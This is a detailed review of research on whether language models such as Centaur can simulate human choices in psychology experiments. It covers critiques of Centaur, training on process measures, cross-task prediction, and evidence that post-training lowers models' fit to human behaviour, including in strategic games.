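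The closest measures are the weights that a model gives to prior probabilities and to new evidence. Bayes' rule says that

log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Both terms on the right should have a weight of 1. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's weights moved towards people's, but this could be a move towards 1 or away from it. Its better performance on the same task suggests that the change did no harm there.

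Nobody seems to have published a test of Centaur on transitivity, the independence axiom or the coherence of its probabilities. Researchers have run such tests on other models, and the methods would work for Centaur too. For example, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests transitivity by asking a model to choose from each pair of options in a set of three and counting how often the choices form a consistent order. It tests independence by checking whether a preference between two lotteries survives when both are mixed with the same third lottery.

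*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides a partial baseline. On its transitivity index, where 1 means no cycles, Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.000 and the lowest-scoring model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.957. Centaur thus comes from a family of models that can be almost perfectly transitive, at least when choosing between investment portfolios. Centaur's adapter is removable, so a researcher could ask the same questions with and without it, and any difference would be the effect of the human data.

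Such a test would need to separate two kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C, but like a person it sometimes picks the option it likes less. In each of the three pairs, it picks the better option with probability p. There are two ways for the choices to form a cycle, and their combined probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

If a model chooses its preferred option in each pair with probability 0.9, 9% of the sets of three choices among three options are cyclic. If the probability is 0.7, 21% are. A model that reproduces human variation will therefore break transitivity fairly often when researchers sample its answers, even if its underlying preferences are transitive. Using only its most probable answer to each question would remove this noise and reveal any systematic inconsistency.

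Independence is the axiom Centaur is most likely to violate, because its training rewards predicting human choices and Kahneman and Tversky's respondents violated independence so often. This is inferred from how Centaur was trained and is not based on a measurement of its choices.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that human data can also make a model more consistent. They used an experiment in which 929 people played attackers. Each participant stated how likely it was that new security measures protected one target, the other or both, then decided whether to attack and where. GPT-4.1 almost always attacked the target it had just rated most likely to be protected. After fine-tuning on only 30 people's answers, it did so less than half as often.

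This is a clear mismatch between beliefs and actions that most people avoided, and training models to imitate people reduced it. It does not violate an axiom, since a valuable target may be worth attacking even if it is probably protected. The fine-tuned models also gave more varied answers. The original model produced 19 different combinations of beliefs in 929 simulated responses, compared with 340 for people and 374 for the model tuned on 30 randomly chosen answers. However, none of the fine-tuned models reproduced the statistical relationships that the original study found.

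### When Centaur plays by itself

Most of Centaur's scores measure how well it predicts a real person's next choice, given everything that person has done so far. To replace participants, Centaur would have to do the harder task of simulating a whole session, basing each choice on its own earlier ones.

A model can be good at predicting a person's next choice but bad at simulating their behaviour from scratch. Suppose a person picks one slot machine 55 times, realises that it has stopped paying, and then picks a different one 45 times. A rule that predicts the person will repeat their last choice makes only one mistake in 99 predictions. But if we use the rule to generate the choices, it never switches machines.

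Binz and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices in the horizon task, the two-step task and a game about predicting other players' moves. In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and have either one or several choices left. Trying an unfamiliar machine is more useful when they have several, because they can use what they learn. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In the two-step task, its simulated players varied in how they learned, as real players do. Some repeated choices that had been rewarded, others reasoned about where each choice led, and some did both.

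Namazova and colleagues found much worse results in three tasks:

- In a slot machine game, the better machine became the worse one after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted less than Llama did. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random.
- In the horizon task, Centaur did not change its behaviour with the number of choices left as people do, and its choices did not improve over the session as people's did.
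- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur more often stuck to an old rule or abandoned a correct one than people did. This task was not in its training data.

The first of these results is weaker than the others. The researchers compared the models with an artificial learner, not with people, and they used the instruction-tuned version of Llama instead of the base model.

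The two teams' results for the horizon task conflict, and no published analysis explains why. This may be partly because they measured different things. A simulated group can match people's average reward even if its choices don't depend on how many are left. But Binz and colleagues also measured exploration directly and found that it was similar to people's, which is harder to reconcile with the later result. Running both analyses on the same simulated sessions would help to explain the conflict.

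In Binz and colleagues' prediction game, Centaur predicted the moves of human players with 64% accuracy but those of artificial players with only 35%, much as the original human participants had. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant Centaur had picked up on something important about human cognition. In the slot machine game, however, Centaur also predicted Namazova and colleagues' artificial learner better than Llama did. That learner follows a formula psychologists use to describe human learning, so it may have been human-like enough for Centaur's training on human choices to help.

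### Shortcuts and missing limits

Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without following the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised this possibility after removing crucial information from the instructions. Researchers at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and tried three changes:

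- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in the session.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after the first and third changes, and on two of the four when only the choices were left. The researchers conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

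Centaur does use the instructions, since its predictions were significantly better with the original ones on every task. A person's earlier choices are also legitimate evidence about their next one, and often reveal what the task is. The text after the order to answer J showed a participant who was plainly not obeying, so it was reasonable to predict that they would continue to disobey. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a good fit is weak evidence that Centaur would react as people do if a researcher changed the instructions. Many experiments study the effects of such changes.

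In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested such changes and reported "wildly implausible behaviour". A Science news story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025), gives two examples. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It also produced reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to do so.

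Psych-101 includes a digit memory task, so Centaur was trained on examples of people forgetting digits. It still did not acquire a general limit on memory, probably because the digits remain in the prompt when it answers and are easy to copy. This is a serious fault in a model meant to stand in for people, though it would be an advantage in an adviser. It also shows that training a model on human errors does not always give it the limitation that caused them.

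### Prediction without explanation

Bowers and colleagues also argue that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that a theory of memory should rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. A model trained the way Centaur was rules out almost nothing, because it could fit data showing that pattern just as well. Orr and colleagues therefore call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They add that many of the original experiments used pictures or timed displays, and that nobody has tested people on the text versions that Centaur reads. A difference between Centaur and people could therefore come from converting the experiments to text.

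In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether Centaur's fit requires its fine-tuning. They gave other language models background information about the structure of the two-step task. Some fit the choices nearly as well as Centaur, and the differences were not always statistically significant. If quite different systems can predict the same choices, accurate prediction is weak evidence of how people make them. The comparison covers only one task, so it does not show that background information could replace training on Psych-101 in general.

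Binz and colleagues' best answer is to show that Centaur can help researchers find explanations, even if it isn't an explanation itself. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which ones four experts of varying reliability had approved. The researchers asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more approvals and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

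The researchers turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 (lower is better). The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula predicted badly. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. A new formula that blended the two rules, and that people can still read, scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur.

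An explanation is less important for simulation. Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator can be useful even if nobody understands how it works, as long as it behaves correctly. But without an explanation, researchers cannot tell in advance which new experiments Centaur will get wrong.

### Training on the process as well as the choice

Two players can finish a game with the same score but play differently. One may switch decks after every loss, while the other keeps choosing the same deck for long stretches. Psychologists call measures of such patterns process measures. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used them in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* to test how human Centaur's behaviour is when it plays by itself. Rmus and another of the researchers had also worked on Centaur.

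The researchers used short text versions of three tasks: the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test; the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks with different risks; and a task in which players pay to reveal information before making a judgement. They measured the average distance between each model and 97 people in units of Cohen's d. They also trained a classifier to tell people from models and recorded how often it mistook a model's session for a person's.

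Centaur's distance from people was 0.44. The general-purpose models were much further away, at 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifier classified 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, compared with at most 20% for the other models. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Namazova and colleagues, because Centaur can be much closer to people than general-purpose models are and still make errors that distinguish it from people.

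Rmus and colleagues then tried to close the remaining gap by fine-tuning other models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on the tasks themselves. One method trained them on individual human choices, as Binz and colleagues had done. The other added a penalty for unusual process measures:

Loss = L + λ Σ wₖ((fₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

L is the ordinary loss on individual choices. For each process measure k, f is the model's expected value over a session, μ is the human average, σ is the human standard deviation and w is the measure's importance. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model that repeats its choice 30% of the time is one standard deviation below the human average, so this measure adds w to the sum.

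The table shows averages over the five model sizes. The last three columns give the share of sessions that the classifier took for human.

| Training | Distance from people | Measures used in training | Other measures, same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% | 43% | not applicable |
| Individual choices | 0.40 | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Choices and process measures | 0.22 | 66% | 39% | 20% |

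The penalty worked very well on the measures it targeted, and the largest model passed as human in 90.5% of sessions. But the benefit mostly disappeared on measures the researchers had left out, and it disappeared almost entirely on a different task. Training on one task does not seem to teach a model how humans make decisions in general, so researchers have to specify what they want it to copy.

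The penalty also pulls every simulated session towards the human average, so it could make the simulated people too similar to one another. Cohen's d would not show this similarity because it compares averages.

### Following one person across tasks

Psych-101 does not link the records of people who took part in more than one experiment, so Centaur can learn that someone who chooses cautiously in a gambling session tends to keep doing so, but not whether the same person would also be impatient or generous. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected data to fill this gap. They used twelve tasks in four groups: slot machine games, choices involving risk or delay, learning and judging patterns, and social decisions such as how to share money. Each of the 601 American participants did tasks from two of the groups.

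Their model, Cross-Centaur, receives a person's complete record in one task and a description of another, and predicts what the same person did in the second task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B first on Psych-101 and then on the new data. They call the model from the first step "Centaur", but it is much smaller than the original Centaur and comes from a different model family.

Cross-Centaur had a lower negative log-likelihood than the intermediate model on people who were not in the training data, by 0.04 to 0.08 in all eight comparisons between groups of tasks. The intermediate model did worse than plain Qwen3-8B in five of the eight, so training on Psych-101 made this small model a poorer predictor in much of the new setting. This is consistent with Minitaur's weaker results outside its training data.

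The researchers replaced the person's record with another person's, or removed it, to check whether the gain came from information about that person. The table gives the negative log-likelihood for each group of tasks.

| Task to predict | Same person's record | Stranger's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Patterns | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
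| Social decisions | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

Even a stranger's record helped a little, perhaps because it shows how people generally respond to such tasks. Having the right person's record added the most for risk and delay and for social decisions. It added very little for patterns, where most of the gain came from having any record at all. Choices about risk, delay and sharing therefore seem to reflect lasting traits more than judgements about patterns do.

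The benefit was smaller for tasks that were missing from the training data altogether. Cross-Centaur beat the intermediate model on nine of the twelve tasks, mostly by narrow margins, and did slightly worse on the one-shot gambles. Its simulated players were also too alike. In one slot machine game, they varied less than people did in how much reward they missed through poor choices.

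## How post-training changes the fit to human behaviour

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to be more human-like and then checked whether it had lost other abilities. Most developers instead train models to be useful assistants and seldom check whether the models still respond as people do. Binz and colleagues made this check with Psych-201 in their 2026 paper on post-training.

Psych-201 contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. It includes all of Psych-101 and has more than three times as many participants. The researchers used social media to ask for data, and people from more than 35 institutions contributed, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. The new experiments cover subjects such as word associations, phishing emails and dilemmas about driverless cars. As in Psych-101, each record is a text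 version of one person's whole session. Many also give details such as the person's age and nationality.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

The researchers used three families of open models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. They ran each model on the sessions of participants set aside for testing. For each experiment, they used Cohen's d to compare the negative log-likelihoods of a base model and its post-trained version, then averaged the results across experiments.

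Base models predicted human behaviour better than post-trained models in nearly every comparison. Fit fell by an average of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

These effects are small, since even 0.2 counts as small by convention. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen score from a reasoning model would be worse than one from its base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

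But a small d can still matter for a simulation, because scores vary a lot from response to response even for the best possible model. Suppose 80% of people choose option A and 20% choose B. The table compares three models.

| | Matches people | Overconfident | Prefers the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to A | 80% | 93% | 40% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
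| Human choices predicted correctly | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Simulated people who choose B | 20% | 7% | 60% |

If we use the spread of single responses, the first two models differ by a d of about 0.11, yet the overconfident model would produce option B only about a third as often as people choose it. Participants' average scores vary less, so if we used their spread instead, the same d would mean a smaller change.

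The researchers tested post-trained models on plain transcripts, without the chat template that normally marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. This does not seem to have put them at a disadvantage, since instruction-tuned models did even worse with their templates, especially in the Qwen3 family.

A more important limit is that the models had to assign probabilities to each response immediately. The loss of 0.14 therefore measures the effect of reasoning training on immediate responses, and is weak evidence about those the model would give after working through a problem.

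### A wider gap in newer models

Binz and colleagues also compared four generations of Qwen. The average loss of fit was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models got better at predicting people.

In these figures, post-training removed more of the fit to human behaviour in newer generations. The growing gap does not mean that each new assistant fit human behaviour less well than the last one, because the gap also widens when a base model improves a lot and its post-trained version improves a little.

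We can't tell from this comparison which part of post-training caused the trend, because developers change many things between generations. The trend also comes from a single model family. Still, it means researchers can't assume the newest assistant is the best stand-in for people.

### Are post-trained models just less random?

Post-trained models often give nearly all the probability to one answer. This overconfidence alone could worsen their scores, even if their most probable answers were still the most common human ones. The overconfident model in the table is an example.

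Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring accuracy, or how often participants chose the option the model rated most likely, in experiments with a fixed set of options. Making a model more certain of its top option doesn't change its accuracy, as the first two columns of the table show. But post-trained models were less accurate than their base models in all three families. Post-training must therefore have changed which option some models rated most likely in some cases, so greater certainty cannot be the only cause.

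Overconfidence could still be the main cause. We can't tell from the accuracy result how much of the lost fit came from changes in the models' top choices and how much from overconfidence. To find out, researchers could rescale each model's probabilities to the level of certainty that best fits people, then compare the models again. Any remaining gap would come from something other than certainty.

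Reinforcement learning can cause both changes. Developers usually reward answers that raters like but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If p(y) is the earlier probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward, the ideal result of this training is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% and B 40%, the reward for A is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so its probability becomes 92%. If the reward favours B by the same amount, B becomes the favourite at 83%.

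Hu and colleagues found that the effect of instruction tuning depends on how much people disagree. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on SimBench, where models predict how a group's answers divide among the options. On questions that nearly everyone answered the same way, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions tuning made predictions worse. For a question with two options, tuning stopped helping at a split of roughly 76% to 24%.

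A mediation analysis split the effect of tuning into the part that came through less varied output and the rest. Less varied output lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points, while the other effects raised them by 6.46. Tuning therefore helped overall, although some small models got worse. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning.

The two teams tested different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities, but prompted the tuned models to state percentages because that worked much better for them. The tuned models' percentages therefore described a group of people. The Psych-201 test used the models' own probabilities to predict one person's next response. A tuned model may be good at describing a group but bad at predicting an individual's next response.

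Other scoring methods can favour predictable models. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had post-trained models play psychological tasks themselves. For each task, they trained a small neural network on human records, partly from Psych-201, and scored each model's actions by the probability the network gave them. In one task, players judge whether the current item matches one from a few steps earlier. A rule that always answers "no match" had an average log-likelihood of −0.249, better than real people's −0.458. A model that lacks human variation can therefore outscore real people on this measure, even though it can look too certain on Binz and colleagues' measure.

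### Did more rational answers replace human ones?

The Decoder reports that the loss of fit averaged 0.18 in psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language), 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would explain the loss of fit in reasoning experiments.

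But this is an inference from where the losses occurred. Negative log-likelihood and accuracy both compare a model's answers with the participants' answers, so a model loses points both for correctly answering a question that a participant got wrong and for making an error that the participant did not make. Neither measure shows whether the post-trained models' new answers were better.

This explanation also fits the largest loss poorly, because that loss is on the language experiments, and many of these, such as free word association, have no rational answer. If someone reads "bread" and replies "butter", a model that expects "bakery" is not more rational. For these experiments, Binz and colleagues instead propose that base models are models of human language and that post-training moves them away from it.

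*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites evidence that post-training narrows the range of opinions a model expresses and that post-trained models fail to reproduce the biases people show when answering surveys. It also cites the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that instruction tuning can add biases. A model can therefore become less human-like without becoming more rational. In one-shot games and lotteries, which the next section covers, post-trained models predict people better than base models do, so post-training does not always reduce the fit to human behaviour.

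A direct test would use the Psych-201 experiments that have right answers, such as its logic problems. For questions that most people get wrong, researchers could check whether post-training moved probability from the common human error to the right answer or to some other error.

The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that good performance and human-likeness often go together. They varied how much of the session three models could remember. In 17 tasks where each decision has a best answer, they found an average correlation of 0.43 between performance and the human-likeness score. Part of this correlation may arise because the score favours predictable players, and more memory also made the models more predictable. In the matching task, however, a full record of the session raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy, averaged over matches and non-matches, from 50% to 78% but lowered its human-likeness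 score. These results don't show what post-training does, because all three models had already been through it.

### Describing the participant

Researchers often try to make an assistant more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by starting each session with an interview that included details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

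The interviews had almost no effect on the fit, with average effects ranging from d = −0.02 to 0.02, and base models gained no more than instruction-tuned ones. According to The Decoder, the result was the same in experiments on development, where a participant's age should be especially informative.

One likely reason is that the transcript already contains better information. Fifty choices in a gambling game are good evidence of how cautious a person is, and knowing their age adds little. If so, descriptions could still help with the first few responses, or when there is no record. A record of what someone did in a different task is more useful than a description, as Asano and colleagues showed with Cross-Centaur.

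Descriptions can even worsen predictions about groups. Hu and colleagues asked five models to predict answers to the same survey questions, first for the whole population and then for one group within it. Every model scored lower for the group, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. Scores fell most for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and least for men and women (1.2 points). The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions.

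Despite these results, a set of descriptions could still produce a believable range of answers across a group, even if each simulated person is a poor match for the real one. That may be enough to estimate an election result, but not to predict how a particular patient will respond to treatment.

### The alignment tax

Binz and colleagues interpret the lost fit as a form of "alignment tax", in which a model partly loses abilities from its first stage of training when developers turn it into an assistant. Developers have found ways to reduce such losses on standard benchmarks. Binz and colleagues conclude that these methods do not protect human-likeness, but their evidence is indirect because they compared released models rather than versions of one model trained with and without the methods.

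The results show that current post-training reduces the fit to human behaviour. They don't show that this loss is necessary to make a useful assistant, although the word "tax" suggests it is. Further training can also improve the fit, as it did for Centaur on tasks outside its training data. But Centaur is not a general assistant, so it doesn't settle whether one model can be a useful assistant and also fit human behaviour well.

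Simulating laboratory experiments may not require a general assistant. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE from established ideas in psychology, such as fading memories and learning from wrong predictions. They trained it only on transcripts from 137 of the experiments in Psych-201. CORE has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur, but its total negative log-likelihood on new sessions was a third lower. The comparison probably favours CORE, because it trained on other sessions from all 137 experiments, while Centaur trained on only some of those experiments.

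When CORE played through the experiments by itself, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It did worst on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory that CORE lacks. This is a reason to keep using language models for those topics.

### Should models be like people?

The forum post *Should we train LLMs to be human?* (2026) asks whether the loss of human-likeness is a problem and gives an argument for each side. A model that responds less like a person may be worse at understanding what people want. But some human behaviour, such as crying halfway through a task, is unhelpful in an assistant.

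The post also discusses which human traits disappear, whether developers remove them on purpose, and whether a model that stops behaving like a person also becomes worse at predicting people. Its evidence on the first question comes from *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), a study the post's author worked on. The researchers gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety and inner speech, then looked for the single combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. That combination accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next best for 12.0%.

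They called this combination the Pinocchio dimension because models with high scores were more likely to agree with statements about feelings and other inner experiences. The forum post suggests that developers may be training out traits such as neuroticism. The revised version of the study is more cautious. People rated 289 of the statements, and a statement's link to the dimension depended on how much it concerned inner life, but even more on how socially desirable it was to agree with it. A model's position therefore partly reflects a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

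The study did not compare models before and after post-training, so it could not show that post-training caused these differences. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They also note that models from the same company can differ widely, which is a reason to doubt that developers choose the result deliberately. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, the lowest score in the sample. The highest was 8.1.

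Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, made the missing comparison with 67 pairs of base and post-trained models. They split the dimension into two scales from 0 to 1. On the first, agreement with warm statements, such as that little things can make one happy, rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. On the second, agreement with statements about distress, loss of control and similar faults changed by only 0.04 on average, but individual pairs ranged from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.41.

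Post-training nearly always added a warm personality, while its effect on admissions of distress depended on the model. Larger post-trained models admitted less distress than smaller ones, but base models showed no such pattern. The developers of Olmo released versions from each stage of training, and in these models the large changes in admitted distress came with supervised fine-tuning. The choice of example answers may therefore affect this trait more than later reinforcement learning does.

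Some of the change could come from the answer format, because the base models could only answer with a number from the scale, while the post-trained models answered in their usual chat format. Neither questionnaire study compared the models' answers with real people's, so neither can show whether the added warmth made models more or less human-like.

The later study provides some evidence that models can still describe human distress even when they deny having it. In an earlier round with 41 assistants, the quarter that reported the least distress had an average agreement of 0.19 when answering as themselves, but 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The tuned models' good results on SimBench also suggest that a model can become less like a person and retain a lot of information about people.

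That knowledge has gaps. On SimBench, even the best models predicted people's scores on tests of conspiracy beliefs and manipulativeness very badly, often worse than assigning every answer the same probability. The post-trained models in Liu and colleagues' gambling experiment also predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value far more often than they do. To find out whether post-training caused such errors, researchers would need to have a base model and its post-trained version predict the same people's choices, prompting each in the way that works best for it.

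## Base and post-trained models in strategic games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (March 2026), Shapira and colleagues had base and post-trained models predict the same people's decisions. They used 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models ranged from 135 million to 72 billion weights and predicted 10,050 decisions from games with several rounds.

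There were four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, from $100 to $1 million, and the other player accepts or rejects. Delay is costly. With a discount factor of 0.9, $100 in the second round is worth only as much as $90 in the first.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller who may value a product differently make each other price offers.
- In persuasion, a seller sends messages about a product, and a buyer who cannot see its quality decides whether to buy it.
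- In repeated matrix games, two players choose at the same time, and a table gives their payoffs for each combination of choices. One of these was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. The other was the battle of the sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but disagree about how.

People played against language models. In the first three games they saw only a name for their opponent, and in the matrix games they knew it might be a person or a machine. They might have played differently against someone they knew to be human, but this doesn't obviously favour either model in a pair, since both had to predict the same decisions.

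### From token probabilities to a score

Each prompt contained the game so far and ended partway through a structured answer, so that the next token should be a decision such as "accept" or "reject". The researchers read the model's probabilities for these tokens and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For example, if a model gave "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, the predicted chance of acceptance was 54/(54 + 36), or 60%.

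Each model's score was the Pearson correlation between its predictions and people's decisions, coded as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

Shapira and colleagues filtered the pairs separately for each kind of game. They dropped a pair if either model gave the decision tokens an average total probability below 80%, because rescaling a small total can turn noise into a confident prediction. They also dropped a pair if both models had correlations below 0.3, because comparing two poor predictors is not very informative.

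| Game | All pairs: base wins | All pairs: post-trained wins | After filtering: base wins | After filtering: post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 100 | 20 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 87 | 33 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 94 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 99 | 21 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 380 | 100 | 213 | 22 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed both filters, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. They also won most of the unfiltered comparisons, but by less than 4 to 1, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than the ratio. The filters made the most difference in persuasion, where base models led 35 to 17 among the pairs that passed the first filter, and the second filter removed 13 of the post-trained models' 17 wins.

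The comparisons are also not fully independent, because Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs and some pairs share a model. The significance tests assume independence, so they somewhat overstate the certainty of the results.

Base models kept their lead under nearly all the game rules tested. The main exception was bargaining with a discount factor of 0.8 for the first player, where they won only 10 to 7. In persuasion, they won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the product's quality, but 32 to 14 when the seller did not. The gap also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion weights and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

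Even the winning models' correlations were rarely above 0.5. But a good predictor can have a low correlation, because single decisions are hard to predict. If the true chances of acceptance were spread evenly between 20% and 80%, a predictor that knew each chance exactly would still have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the decisions.

### Asking for a prediction of a human

A post-trained model might do badly because it gives the decision it would recommend. If so, telling it to predict another person's decision should help.

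Shapira and colleagues tested this by varying the prompt. In one version they told the model to predict what a participant had decided, and in another they made it an outside observer. Each of the others described a player who was inexperienced, selfish, concerned with fairness or guided by gut feeling. Base models still outperformed post-trained models in every version.

Telling models to predict a human therefore did not close the gap. This fits the earlier gambling experiment, in which models told to predict people's choices still overestimated how closely people follow expected value. A model can correctly treat the question as being about someone else and still mispredict what that person will do.

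Four of the prompt variations failed because too few pairs passed the filters. Three of these replaced the structured ending with looser text such as "The decision is:". With the two loosest endings, the total probability that base models assigned to the decision tokens fell from about 90% to below 10%. Base models may predict these games better, but they need a carefully built prompt.

### Where post-trained models win

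The result reversed when there was no history of play to take into account.

| Decisions | Base wins | Post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
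| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Of the three first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is statistically significant. The change between the first round and later rounds is much clearer. The players, rules and models are the same in both, so differences between data sets cannot explain the change.

The one-shot games came from another data set, with 2,416 computer-generated games and about 93,000 human decisions. In each game, two players each chose once between two options. Post-trained models did better than base models on all twelve types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, although they had done worse when people played that game repeatedly.

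This result is open to doubt because the appendix lists correlations with human choices in the one-shot games that all lie between −0.13 and 0.16. No pair with those values would pass the 0.3 filter, so either the count of 57 to 14 comes from a different calculation or the list contains an error. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The lottery data consist of 1,001 choices between two gambles, with no opponent. The appendix fits the published count better here, but it also shows that the reversal depends on the model family. Before filtering, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs and the post-trained model in 8, while 3 were tied to two decimal places. Post-trained models did better overall because of large gains in other families. The table compares two pairs.

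| Correlation with human decisions | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | Qwen2.5 72B, base | Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| Repeated matrix games | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Lotteries | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The post-trained Llama and Qwen models did about equally well on lotteries, although Llama's base model could hardly do the task and Qwen's already could. Post-training may therefore help with lotteries mainly by teaching a model to understand the question, and add little when the base model already understands it.

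### Are post-trained models closer to the norm?

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to a "normative bias", arguing that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what theory or good manners recommend. This improves the predictions when people behave that way but worsens them when they do not, as in long games, where people depart from the theory by bluffing, retaliating and returning favours.

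Their direct evidence uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can involve chance. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. When the other driver goes straight with probability q, the average payoffs are

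swerve: 3(1 − q) + 1q

go straight: 4(1 − q)

These are equal when q is one half. If both drivers go straight half the time, neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

The researchers calculated the equilibrium probability for each one-shot game and compared it with people's choices and models' predictions. The correlation with equilibrium was 0.62 for people and averaged 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. In 59 of 76 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model was closer to equilibrium.

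This is consistent with a shift towards the norm, since post-trained models follow equilibrium more closely than base models do, and people's choices in these games follow it fairly well. But it does not show a bias, because post-trained models were still further from equilibrium than people were on this measure, and a model that only got better at reading the payoffs would also move closer to both equilibrium and people's choices. Evidence of bias would have to come from games in which people depart from equilibrium, where a biased model would err towards it.

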